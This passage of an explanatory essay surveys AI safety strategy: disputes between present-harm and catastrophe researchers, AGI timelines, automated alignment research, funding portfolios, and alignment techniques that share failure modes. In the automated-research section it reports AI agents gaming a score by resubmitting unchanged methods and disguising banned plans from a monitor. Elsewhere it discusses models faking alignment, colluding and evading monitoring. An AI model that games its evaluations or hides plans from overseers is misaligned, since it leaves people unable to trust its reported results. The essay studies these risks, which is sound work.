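There is no comparable experiment on legislators, and the available cases are mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 at the height of the argument and revoked by President Trump in January 2025, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Its breadth counts against the idea that talk of extinction had pushed all other concerns aside.

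Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month fits the critics' account better. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects connected with catastrophe, and one covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international and national processes were the best place to deal with other harms. This division of labour is reasonable for a short summit, provided those processes get time and money too.

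Legislators have also acted on the distraction complaint. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee concluded that fears of extinction were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, though it couldn't rule out a catastrophe. Other British politicians were open to the opposite message. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Adding a name to a statement takes only a few minutes, so we can infer little from this about how those politicians spent the rest of their time.

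Some grants to groups that work on present harms grew during 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. This evidence covers only one funder and two recipients, and the grants might have been larger still if extinction had not been in the news, but it makes a sudden collapse in funding unlikely. Competition for money is also limited because funders have different purposes. A foundation set up to fight racial injustice, for example, was probably never going to pay for alignment research.

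The critics' best evidence comes from AI companies' own rules. Many leading developers publish safety frameworks that name *triggers*, which are test results that require the company to add safeguards or hold a model back. Silva points out that these frameworks concentrate on biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no trigger for discrimination. Under such a framework, a company has to act if its model could help someone build a weapon, but not if the model regularly disadvantages Black housing applicants. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and refers such cases to an independent ethics committee.

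A company whose framework has no trigger for discrimination may still address it through other policies, and it has to obey the law. The omission doesn't show that concern about extinction displaced attention to discrimination, because without that concern the companies might have published no frameworks.

### Two research fields

How researchers spend their time is easier to study because they publish papers. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The share about safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent and overtook the share about ethics, which covers subjects such as discrimination, privacy and accountability.

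Safety research can overtake ethics research without crowding it out. The conferences accepted 6,946 of these papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, and the number on safety grew from about 35 to about 1,290. A field that kept the same share would still have published nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. Safety research could have drawn people from ethics, but it could equally have drawn them from other topics, which account for the large majority of papers.

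Silva's figures are more informative about what safety researchers study. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Part of this gap follows from the definitions. The classifier had to put each paper in a single category, and Silva defined safety as work on problems such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control, so a paper mainly about discrimination went into ethics. But a safety paper could still have mentioned race in passing, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention it at all.

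Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else. The remaining 6,442 papers were split almost equally between safety and ethics, and about a tenth matched both lists. They then drew a network linking any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper.

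In this network, 83.1 per cent of links joined people in the same category. Safety and ethics researchers were also further apart than they would be if the labels were assigned at random, with 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs within five links of each other, compared with an expected 21.5 per cent. The fields were connected mainly through a few people, with the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lying on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between them.

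Roytburg and Miller call this a schism, but some of their numbers make the divide look less severe. Just over half of the authors in the network had published work that matched both keyword lists. Pairs of ethics researchers were even less likely to be within five links of each other (15.0 per cent) than safety–ethics pairs. The reliance on a few well-connected authors is also mostly normal for this network, since the figure was 52.9 per cent with random labels. The safety keywords include "interpretability" and "jailbreaking", which attract many researchers with no view about extinction in particular. The study therefore shows a moderate separation between research topics, but it can't show how far apart the people making the two complaints are.

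Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers say about the other field. (Kasirzadeh is the philosopher whose accumulative model links present harms to catastrophe.) They gathered 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety researchers, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They sorted the results into four groups:

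- *disengagement*, which accounted for 95.4 per cent of papers;
- *compartmentalised coexistence*, in which a paper acknowledges the other field but keeps to its own agenda (72 papers);
- *critical bridging*, which looks for shared problems while being open about disagreements (59 papers);
- *radical confrontation*, which tries to discredit the other side (32 papers).

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper could receive the lowest scores just by never mentioning the other field. Someone writing about a faster way to find errors in a model has little reason to mention the dispute. The small number of confrontational papers is more informative, because it suggests that the public quarrel takes up very little of the research. The two fields also share several concerns, including opaque models, results that others can't reproduce and weak governance.

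### Proposals for common ground

Attempts to reconcile the two sides began before ChatGPT. *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2018) suggested that the two sides work together to make AI researchers care more about the social effects of their work, and to support technical designs and policies that help in both the near and long term. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argued that people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies and collaborations, because these may shape how people handle much more powerful systems. It added that people working on immediate problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

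Prunkl and Whittlestone hoped that clearer language would remove some of the disagreement. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. The underlying disagreement was about whether work on the problem was important and useful yet, which a survey about dates could not settle. Prunkl and Whittlestone therefore ask researchers to state whether they mean advanced systems or distant effects, and to explain the beliefs behind their priorities.

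Clearer language won't help when people understand each other and still disagree. For such cases, Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow from constitutional law the *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people agree on what to do and set aside why. Supporters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, could accept the same list of rights without sharing a philosophy. Stix and Maas think this makes sense when a practical problem is urgent and nobody expects to settle the underlying argument soon.

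People worried about present harms and people worried about future catastrophes might be able to work together on norms for publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation, and protection from surveillance and manipulation. For example, someone who wants to protect citizens' privacy today can vote for the same limits on surveillance as someone who fears that a future government could use it to fix its values in place forever.

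Stix and Maas also explain how such an agreement can fail. It may break down without warning when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out where the shared interest ends. It may cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. Or it may be too vague to commit anybody to anything, like a pledge to develop AI "responsibly". They recommend agreeing on something as specific as a certificate that requires named safety tests. Silva's criticism is harder to accommodate because it concerns who decides which harms those tests should cover.

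### Audits and open models

People focused on present harms and people focused on future catastrophes both have reason to support independent audits. According to an article in TIME, auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch AI systems escaping human control or copying themselves. A law might give outside experts access to a model before its release, let them publish what they find and allow a regulator to delay the launch. One team could then check whether the model treats loan applicants differently by race, while another checks whether it tries to disable its monitoring. Neither team could do much without the legal right to examine the model, so they have good reason to campaign for it together. They might still compete for the audit budget later, or disagree about whether a biased model should face the same delay as one that evades its monitors.

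The two groups are more likely to clash over whether companies should release their most capable models openly, so that anyone can download, study and change them. Many people who work on present harms favour openness because it lets outsiders look for bias without the company's permission and keeps a few large companies from controlling the technology. People worried about catastrophe point out that anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and that nobody can recall it. However, some campaigners against deepfake pornography, a present harm, also want restrictions.

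Stix and Maas list publication norms, which could include rules about releasing models, as a promising area for agreement. Both sides might accept a rule that researchers should consider possible misuse before they publish. They would disagree once a company asked whether it could release a particular model. Giving approved researchers access to a closed model would allow outside testing for bias, but the company would still control the model and could decide whom to approve.

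## How does the expected arrival date of advanced AI change the choice?

People who agree about which dangers matter most can still disagree about what to do this year because they expect advanced AI at different times. An engineer may be able to fix a flaw in a current model within weeks, but getting a law passed can take years, and building a new academic field takes longer still. Researchers use the word *timelines* for estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Someone with long timelines can reasonably choose slow projects that make little sense to someone with short ones.

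### When each kind of work is worth most

Toby Ord set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how to deal with it. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that another danger was more urgent, that regulation would have done more good, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to solve her problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

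Other kinds of work are worth more the sooner they happen:

- *Course setting* means finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and changing it. The earlier the change, the less effort people waste.
- *Self-improvement* includes learning skills, gaining political influence and making an organisation less likely to collapse. People who do it early have longer to benefit.
- *Growth* brings in money and people. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.
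- *Serial depth* matters when work has stages that must follow one another, as a builder must finish one storey before starting the next. Ord was least sure how much weight to give this.

He concluded that people should put more effort into direction and growth over the following decade and leave more of the research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is credible, wins academic respect or keeps supporters interested.

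This advice doesn't consistently favor either direct or systemic approaches. Training alignment researchers is a form of growth, but it serves direct work, while persuading a company to hold back a finished model is systemic work that can only happen late. But nearsightedness is a bigger problem for direct work, which depends on the details of systems nobody has built yet, as the early bet on reinforcement learning showed. Serial depth matters more for laws and institutions, because a government has to pass a law, staff a regulator and let it gain experience in that order.

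When Ord was writing, experts in one survey gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, and leading researchers gave 2050. He was therefore thinking about a period of 25 to 35 years. For anyone who now expects such systems within a few years, the same reasoning favours specialist work on the problem as it actually appears.

### The price of a slow project

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the decisive period, when AI begins to transform the world, starts within three years. A project that pays off only after five years will then come too late at least 40 per cent of the time. It keeps at most 60 per cent of its value, so it has to be worth about 1.7 times as much as a project that pays off at once, other things equal. If *P* is the probability that the decisive period starts before the slow project pays off, the slow project has to be worth this many times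 as much:

1 / (1 − P)

| Chance that the project comes too late | How many times as valuable it must be |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 5 |

In the example, the factor is at least 1.7, because the decisive period might also start in the fourth or fifth year. If those years add another 15 percentage points, the factor rises to about 2.2.

Ord applied this reasoning to his own plans in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026). He reckons that it takes about five years to write and publish a book and for it to have a real effect on readers. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book would keep 80 per cent of its value. By transformative AI he means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The book would still be the better choice if, before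 this discount, it was more than 1.25 times as valuable as an alternative with immediate effects. A person's best option is often several times better than the next one, so a discount of this size often wouldn't change the choice. Ord guessed that if someone's best option took five to ten years to have an effect, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for timelines.

The formula undervalues slow projects in one respect, because a half-trained researcher can still help in an emergency. It also overvalues quick ones, since a fix for today's models may be obsolete if advanced AI arrives in fifteen years and works differently. However, Ord points out that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so direct work done now may have more impact. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

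### How far the forecasts disagree

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across intellectual tasks, in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had said it was five to ten years away. Inc. Russia reported in late November that his colleague Shane Legg had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to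 65 per cent. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 years to 100. A panel of experts surveyed in April and May gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. The panel used a demanding definition that includes a limit on cost, which Lee (2026) compares with other groups' definitions in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. In a small online survey of 103 AI researchers in October, 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed and 52.4 per cent said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

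Forecasters who expected faster progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to give the slowest forecasts less weight, although someone can predict 18 months of progress well and still be wrong about when AI will transform the world. The 2027 forecast also rests on uncertain evidence. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned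 that their modelling might contain errors.

The arrival date of advanced AI depends partly on what governments and companies decide, including whether they deliberately slow down. A systemic project that delayed advanced AI would therefore give every slower project more time. One reader of Ord's essay argued, much as MIRI does, that the safety community puts too much effort into solving alignment and too little into gaining time, especially if dangerous systems may arrive soon.

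### The argument over early-arrival scenarios

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that early arrival dates probably deserve more attention than their probability alone would suggest. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, and because returns diminish, each person's contribution will matter more. People who join the field in ten years will be able to help only if AI arrives late, so preparing for an early arrival falls to those already working.

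He compared an extra unit of work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years (*S*, for soon) with one aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away (*L*, for later):

value of S work / value of L work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here *p* is the probability of each scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total effort people will have made by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the three ratios. Their median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on early arrival is about three times as valuable as work on later arrival, even though they thought early arrival only about a fifth as likely. The result depends heavily on the last ratio, for which guesses ranged from 1.4 to 30. Using those values changes the answer from about 0.5 to about 10.

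Cotton-Barratt's other model allows for work done today attracting more work later. If both fields keep growing exponentially, someone who makes one of them 1 per cent larger today leaves it 1 per cent larger whenever AI arrives, so the extra years no longer make work on late scenarios less valuable. This model replaces the last two ratios with the amount of work already done on each problem. With the median guesses, work on late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions, and he concluded that the two kinds of work were of similar value, with a weak case for more attention to early arrival.

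Both models assume diminishing returns, as Ord's argument from neglect does. Cotton-Barratt derives this from ignorance about how hard the problem is. For example, the solution might take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. If researchers will have put in 1,000 years before an early arrival and 10,000 before a late one, an extra year is ten times as likely to complete the solution in the early case. But if the solution were known to need at least 5,000 researcher-years, an extra year would achieve nothing in the early case. This possibility supports the objection that people can change little if AI arrives soon.

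In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue more broadly against concentrating on early arrival. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. By 2027 nobody could train many new researchers or spend tens of billions of dollars well. By 2035 the safety field might be much larger. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, and eight years at those rates would make it two to six times its present size. Progress would also probably be slower around the critical point, which would give institutions more warning.

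MacAskill and Taylor add that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it preserves is likely to go well. Taylor estimated this by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, leaving people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding serious mistakes in how those values develop and combine. For 2027 her figures were

0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21

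and for 2035 they came to 0.27. A project therefore has to reduce takeover risk by about 29 per cent more in the 2027 world to do as much good. On MacAskill's figures it has to do 54 per cent more. They warn that estimates made on another day could easily have favoured 2027.

That hurdle is fairly low, and Forethought's advice depends on who is acting. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably focus on early arrival. Funders should look closer to 2035, because they will have more time to spend money well. People working to improve the future even if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing coups or protecting public debate, should tentatively plan for arrival around 2045. Much systemic work falls into that last group, but an agreement that stops companies from building a dangerous system counts as work against takeover.

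These comparisons leave out how likely each date is. If 2027 were twice as likely as 2035, work aimed at 2027 would be worth more on either author's figures, even if it reduced risk by no more than work aimed at 2035. If the November forecasts are right, they therefore considerably strengthen the case for work aimed at an early arrival.

One safety researcher had already defended work aimed at early arrival in reply to Ord. He gave a 25 per cent chance that AI research would be fully automatic within two and a half years and a 50 per cent chance within five. He argued that an early arrival is riskier, and that it is easier to prepare for because the world would still be much like the present. He also expected most of this work to remain useful if AI came later. A sceptic answered that such work can do harm, because AI companies use the belief that AI is coming soon to justify building it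 first.

Ord thinks governments and academics prepare too little for advanced AI arriving early, and that specialists in AI risk may prepare too little for it arriving late. By 2035 different companies might lead the field, China might make its own advanced chips, and unemployment might have changed what voters will accept. People who loudly predicted an earlier date might have lost credibility. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt worried that too few people might volunteer to prepare for a 1 per cent chance, even if doing so is wise, because someone who spends twenty years on it will probably look foolish afterwards.

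### What automation changes

Ord listed doing work that would be easier later with better tools as one way to waste early research. Such tools have begun to appear for some direct work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking and social bias. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents.

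Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of earlier research. An agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. It could also study the other agents' results before trying again. For each of three to five safety tests, the team calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

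share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so a method that closed half the gap on one test and none on another scored zero. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a person.

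The test favored the agents. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's capabilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. A more informative finding is that human guidance made no clear difference. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

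In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. This suggests a company could use one model to do part of the alignment work on a stronger one, at least for failures the company already knows how to measure.

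The agents also cheated. An AI monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In eight cases an agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might succeed.

The study's main limitation is that agents had a score to improve. A new or rare failure may have no test, and some failures may appear only after days of work, which would make each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Automation therefore reduces the value of some kinds of direct work much more than others. A researcher planning to spend two years reducing sycophancy on existing tests should expect agents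 to do much of that work sooner and for less money.

Wrongly believing that a solution has been found is worse than finding none. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. Even if no AI system sabotages the research, they argue, some of the work involves fuzzy tasks that people find hard to check, and its results could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then release the next system with false confidence in its safety.

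Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. For now, people would still do the direct work of noticing failures nobody has tested for, deciding whether a test measures what matters, and checking research that has no score. AI may soon take over some of this work, because the team also proposes AI tools that would predict rare failures and turn a few examples of a new failure into a test.

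Cheap AI researchers also give funders a reason to keep some money for later. Forethought points out that a funder could employ as many copies of a capable AI researcher as it could afford, without recruiting or training anyone. This works only if such systems are both useful and under control for long enough, and if progress is very fast, there may not be time to spend much.

Systemic work is harder to hand over to AI agents. An agent can draft a law or search incident reports for patterns, but it cannot consent to a treaty on a government's behalf or take legal responsibility for releasing a model. Rival companies also have little reason to trust an inspection by an AI system that one of them controls. If agents can do years of technical research in months, getting people to agree could become the slowest part of preparing for advanced AI, which is a reason to start early. If advanced AI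 is only a year or two away, a new treaty might take too long, but people could still arrange access for outside inspectors or settle who has the authority to stop a training run.

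## How should effort be divided when nobody knows which view is right?

Funders and researchers have to divide money and time before anyone has settled when advanced AI will arrive, whether people can align it, or how much its hidden problems matter. Effective altruists often begin by scoring each problem on three qualities:

- *importance*, how much risk would disappear if people solved the whole problem;
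- *tractability*, how much of the problem people would solve if they put in more effort;
- *neglectedness*, how little effort goes into the problem already.

With precise definitions, the three multiply to give a problem's marginal value:

risk reduction per extra dollar = (risk reduction / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / percentage increase in budget) × (percentage increase in budget / extra dollar)

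Suppose that solving a problem completely would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that a 10 per cent bigger budget would solve 1 per cent of it. If the field spends $100 million a year, an extra $1 million is a 1 per cent increase, which would solve 0.1 per cent of the problem and lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points. If the field already spent $1 billion a year, an extra $1 million would lower the risk by only a tenth as much.

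The formula also guards against double counting. If someone calls a field tractable because nobody has tried the easy projects yet, they have already counted its neglect. But the formula scores each problem separately, while the importance of an alignment method depends on whether any developer would use it.

### Does safety require both kinds of work, or only one?

Suppose researchers have a 0.5 chance of finding a reliable alignment method, and governments and companies have an independent 0.2 chance of building institutions that can control what developers do. A funder can raise one of these chances by 0.1.

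| | Chance of safety now | Gain from adding 0.1 to the technical chance | Gain from adding 0.1 to the institutional chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety requires both** | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| **Either is enough** | 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

If safety requires both technical and institutional success, the funder should strengthen the weaker side, as in the earlier example of finding an alignment method and getting developers to use it. If either is enough, the funder should back the stronger side, technical work, because a technical success makes a difference whenever the institutions fail, which happens four times in five.

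Both rows describe possible situations. A company might ignore a good alignment method because it is expensive. Safety would then require both the method and an institution that makes the company use it. But a method might be so cheap and useful that every developer adopts it without a law. An agreement like the one MIRI wants could also protect people without an alignment method, for as long as governments complied with it.

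A funder who is unsure which row applies can combine them. If *w* is the chance that safety requires both, the expected gain from technical work is

0.02w + 0.08(1 − w)

The gain from institutional work is 0.05 either way. The two options have equal expected gains when *w* is one half, so a funder who thinks safety probably requires both should choose institutional work. The threshold is one half for any two starting chances that differ, provided each improvement costs the same.

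Costs will rarely be equal, though, and they can matter more than the logic. If the institutional improvement costs twice as much, technical work is the better choice unless *w* is above about 92 per cent. If the technical improvement costs twice as much, institutional work is the better choice at every value of *w*. Nobody has good estimates of these costs.

Hendrycks and his co-author argue in their 2022 posts that safety depends on many factors that multiply. Besides a technical solution, they list the cost of a safe system, the safety culture of the laboratory that first builds very capable AI, and whether somebody else releases an unsafe version. When factors multiply, spreading improvements across them can help more than concentrating on one. If safety requires four independent successes, each with a 50 per cent chance, the overall chance is about 6 per cent. Making one of them certain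 raises it to 12.5 per cent. Dividing the same total improvement equally, so that each has a 62.5 per cent chance, raises it to about 15 per cent.

They go too far when they warn that concentrating on the most important factor amounts to setting the others to zero. Legislators, insurers and company boards would still do some work on institutions even if no alignment researcher did, and the institutional chance might stay at 0.2. The chances are also linked. A cheaper alignment method makes a law easier to pass, and a law that requires evidence of safety gives companies a reason to pay for research.

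### The case for a portfolio

Hendrycks and his co-author conclude that the safety community should spread its effort widely. Nobody knows what the biggest problems will be, when very capable AI will arrive or what the first such system will look like, and a community that supports several lines of research doesn't have to answer those questions first. Its members can also spend less time trying to win each other over. The two authors expect a few projects to produce most of the benefit, but doubt that anyone can pick them in advance. They also think that problems become disproportionately harder to deal with the longer people neglect them.

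The last claim is the least certain. A company that postpones security repairs may well pay more later, but some research gets cheaper as better tools and more realistic models become available.

Their advice depends on how uncertain people are. When almost nothing is clear, they would improve the community's general strengths, such as its talent and how fairly it rewards good work. With slightly more knowledge, they would add a few big bets and many small ones, but they would still reject research with no real connection to existential risk. Individuals can specialise, because a person who divides a career among six subjects may never become good at any. They worry, however, that thousands of people will all choose the same subject.

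The post had compared research to financial investment, and an interpretability researcher objected to this in a comment. Investors diversify to reduce *variance*, the spread of possible results, and accept a lower average return in exchange. That makes sense for someone's savings, since losing everything hurts more than doubling the money helps. People trying to prevent extinction only want to make it less likely. Suppose one plan is certain to lower the risk by 2 percentage points, while another has an even chance of lowering it by 4 points or not at all. A cautious investor would prefer the first, but both plans lower the chance of extinction by 2 points on average, so people trying to prevent it have no reason to prefer the steadier one.

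The objection is correct, and it also refutes the simplest reply, that two approaches give humanity two chances. Suppose one success is enough, and spending $10 million on a single approach gives a 30 per cent chance of it. If $5 million gives each of two independent approaches a 15 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 28 per cent, slightly lower than if all the money had gone to one.

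### When spreading effort helps

Diminishing returns change the result. Researchers try the best ideas first, so suppose the first $5 million spent on each approach gives it a 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then 36 per cent, and the funder should split the money even though variance doesn't matter.

The commenter thought that returns probably rise before they fall. A researcher working alone in a new field has nobody to check arguments or share tools with, so the second and third researchers may add more than the first did. He also thought that alignment research might reduce the risk only once it is fully mature. If a method needs 100 researcher-years before it protects anyone, a fund that can pay for 120 should finish one method. Diversifying evenly across four would leave each less than a third complete and protect nobody.

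The *value of information* can justify a small grant even to an approach that looks worse on average. Suppose a funder has $10 million. Approach A reliably produces 5 units of risk reduction per million dollars. Approach B has a 20 per cent chance of producing 15 units per million and otherwise produces nothing, so its average is only 3. Putting everything into A produces 50 units. But the funder could first spend $1 million on B to find out whether it works, and then put the other $9 million into whichever approach is better. If B works, the total is 150 units, and if it fails, the total is 45. The average is

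0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 45 = 66

The pilot is valuable only if the funder can act on its result. If the other $9 million has to go to A before the result comes in, the average falls to 48, which is less than A alone would have produced. Pilots are therefore worth less to people who expect advanced AI within a year or two, unless AI agents can run them quickly.

The commenter agreed that information was a good reason for a varied portfolio. He also stressed *comparative advantage*, meaning that people should consider what they do unusually well. He was far more productive at interpretability than at anything else he had tried, so moving him to a slightly more valuable field could have reduced the total value of the work.

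Neither argument implies that an individual funder should divide each grant budget in the proportions that would suit the whole field. The field can reach a good balance because many funders favour one side. Suppose the ideal division is 60 per cent for direct work and 40 per cent for systemic work, but other funders spend £90 million on direct work and £10 million on systemic work. A funder with £5 million who copied the ideal division would give £3 million to direct work, which already has too much. Even if all £5 million went to systemic work, it would still have only about 14 per cent of the total.

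### Safeguards that fail together

A second approach adds protection only to the extent that it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose a company uses three safeguards, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from one shared cause that defeats all three. That cause occurs 5 per cent of the time, so all three fail together about 5 per cent of the time, fifty times as often as when the failures are independent.

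A fourth safeguard of the same kind would leave the figure at about 5 per cent, while a much less reliable one that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would cut it to about 2.5 per cent.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far this problem affects alignment research. Several AI companies rely on *defence in depth*, which means using several layers of protection so that one can hold when another fails. Dung and Mai considered seven conditions that could defeat a technique:

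- Developers are unable or unwilling to pay its *safety tax*, the cost in money or performance of making a system safe.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Models begin pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training makes a model misbehave widely, as happened when researchers trained models to write insecure computer code.
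- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model extends its alignment training to new situations in a dangerous way.

They then judged which conditions threaten each of seven techniques.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that threaten it, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People's preferences between answers guide the training | 5 |
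| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system judges the answers, using principles that people wrote | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to outperform it | 6 |
| Debate | AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change patterns in a model's internal activity | 2 |
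| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result | 2 or 4 |

The range for iterated amplification reflects an inconsistency in the paper. The summary table lists the technique as not prone to deception or collusion, but the discussion describes it as possibly prone to both.

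The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. They also share five weaknesses. Even if a company used all three, a sudden jump in capability or a model that had learned to fake good behavior could defeat every one of them.

Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. A model that only pretends to be aligned could evade representation engineering, but debate might expose it. Representation engineering doesn't depend on honest debaters, so it could still help if they colluded. Only dangerous generalisation clearly threatens both techniques. But nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general system, and a technique that avoids all seven failure conditions could still fail for another reason.

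The counts also treat every condition as equally likely, but two techniques that share one very likely weakness could be a worse pair than two that share four unlikely ones. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. The ticks and crosses are their judgements about how untested methods would behave, so the ranking of techniques is much less certain than the general point about shared causes.

They left governance and the monitoring of finished systems out of the comparison, though they consider both promising as extra layers. A law that lets an inspector stop a launch can work even if the model has generalised badly from its training, so systemic work has some value as insurance against technical failure. But the inspector may rely on the same tests as the developer, and a model that fools those tests gets past both. Competition can also make both approaches fail, by leading companies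 to skip a costly safeguard and lobby against the law that would have required it.

The two kinds of work are also connected because some techniques will probably make AI safe only if both technical and institutional work succeed. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of the weaknesses shared by techniques with a low safety tax, but their own safety tax is high. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies in a race would accept it. They suggest publicly funded projects and political action to make developers more willing to accept it.

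### What 53 experts thought

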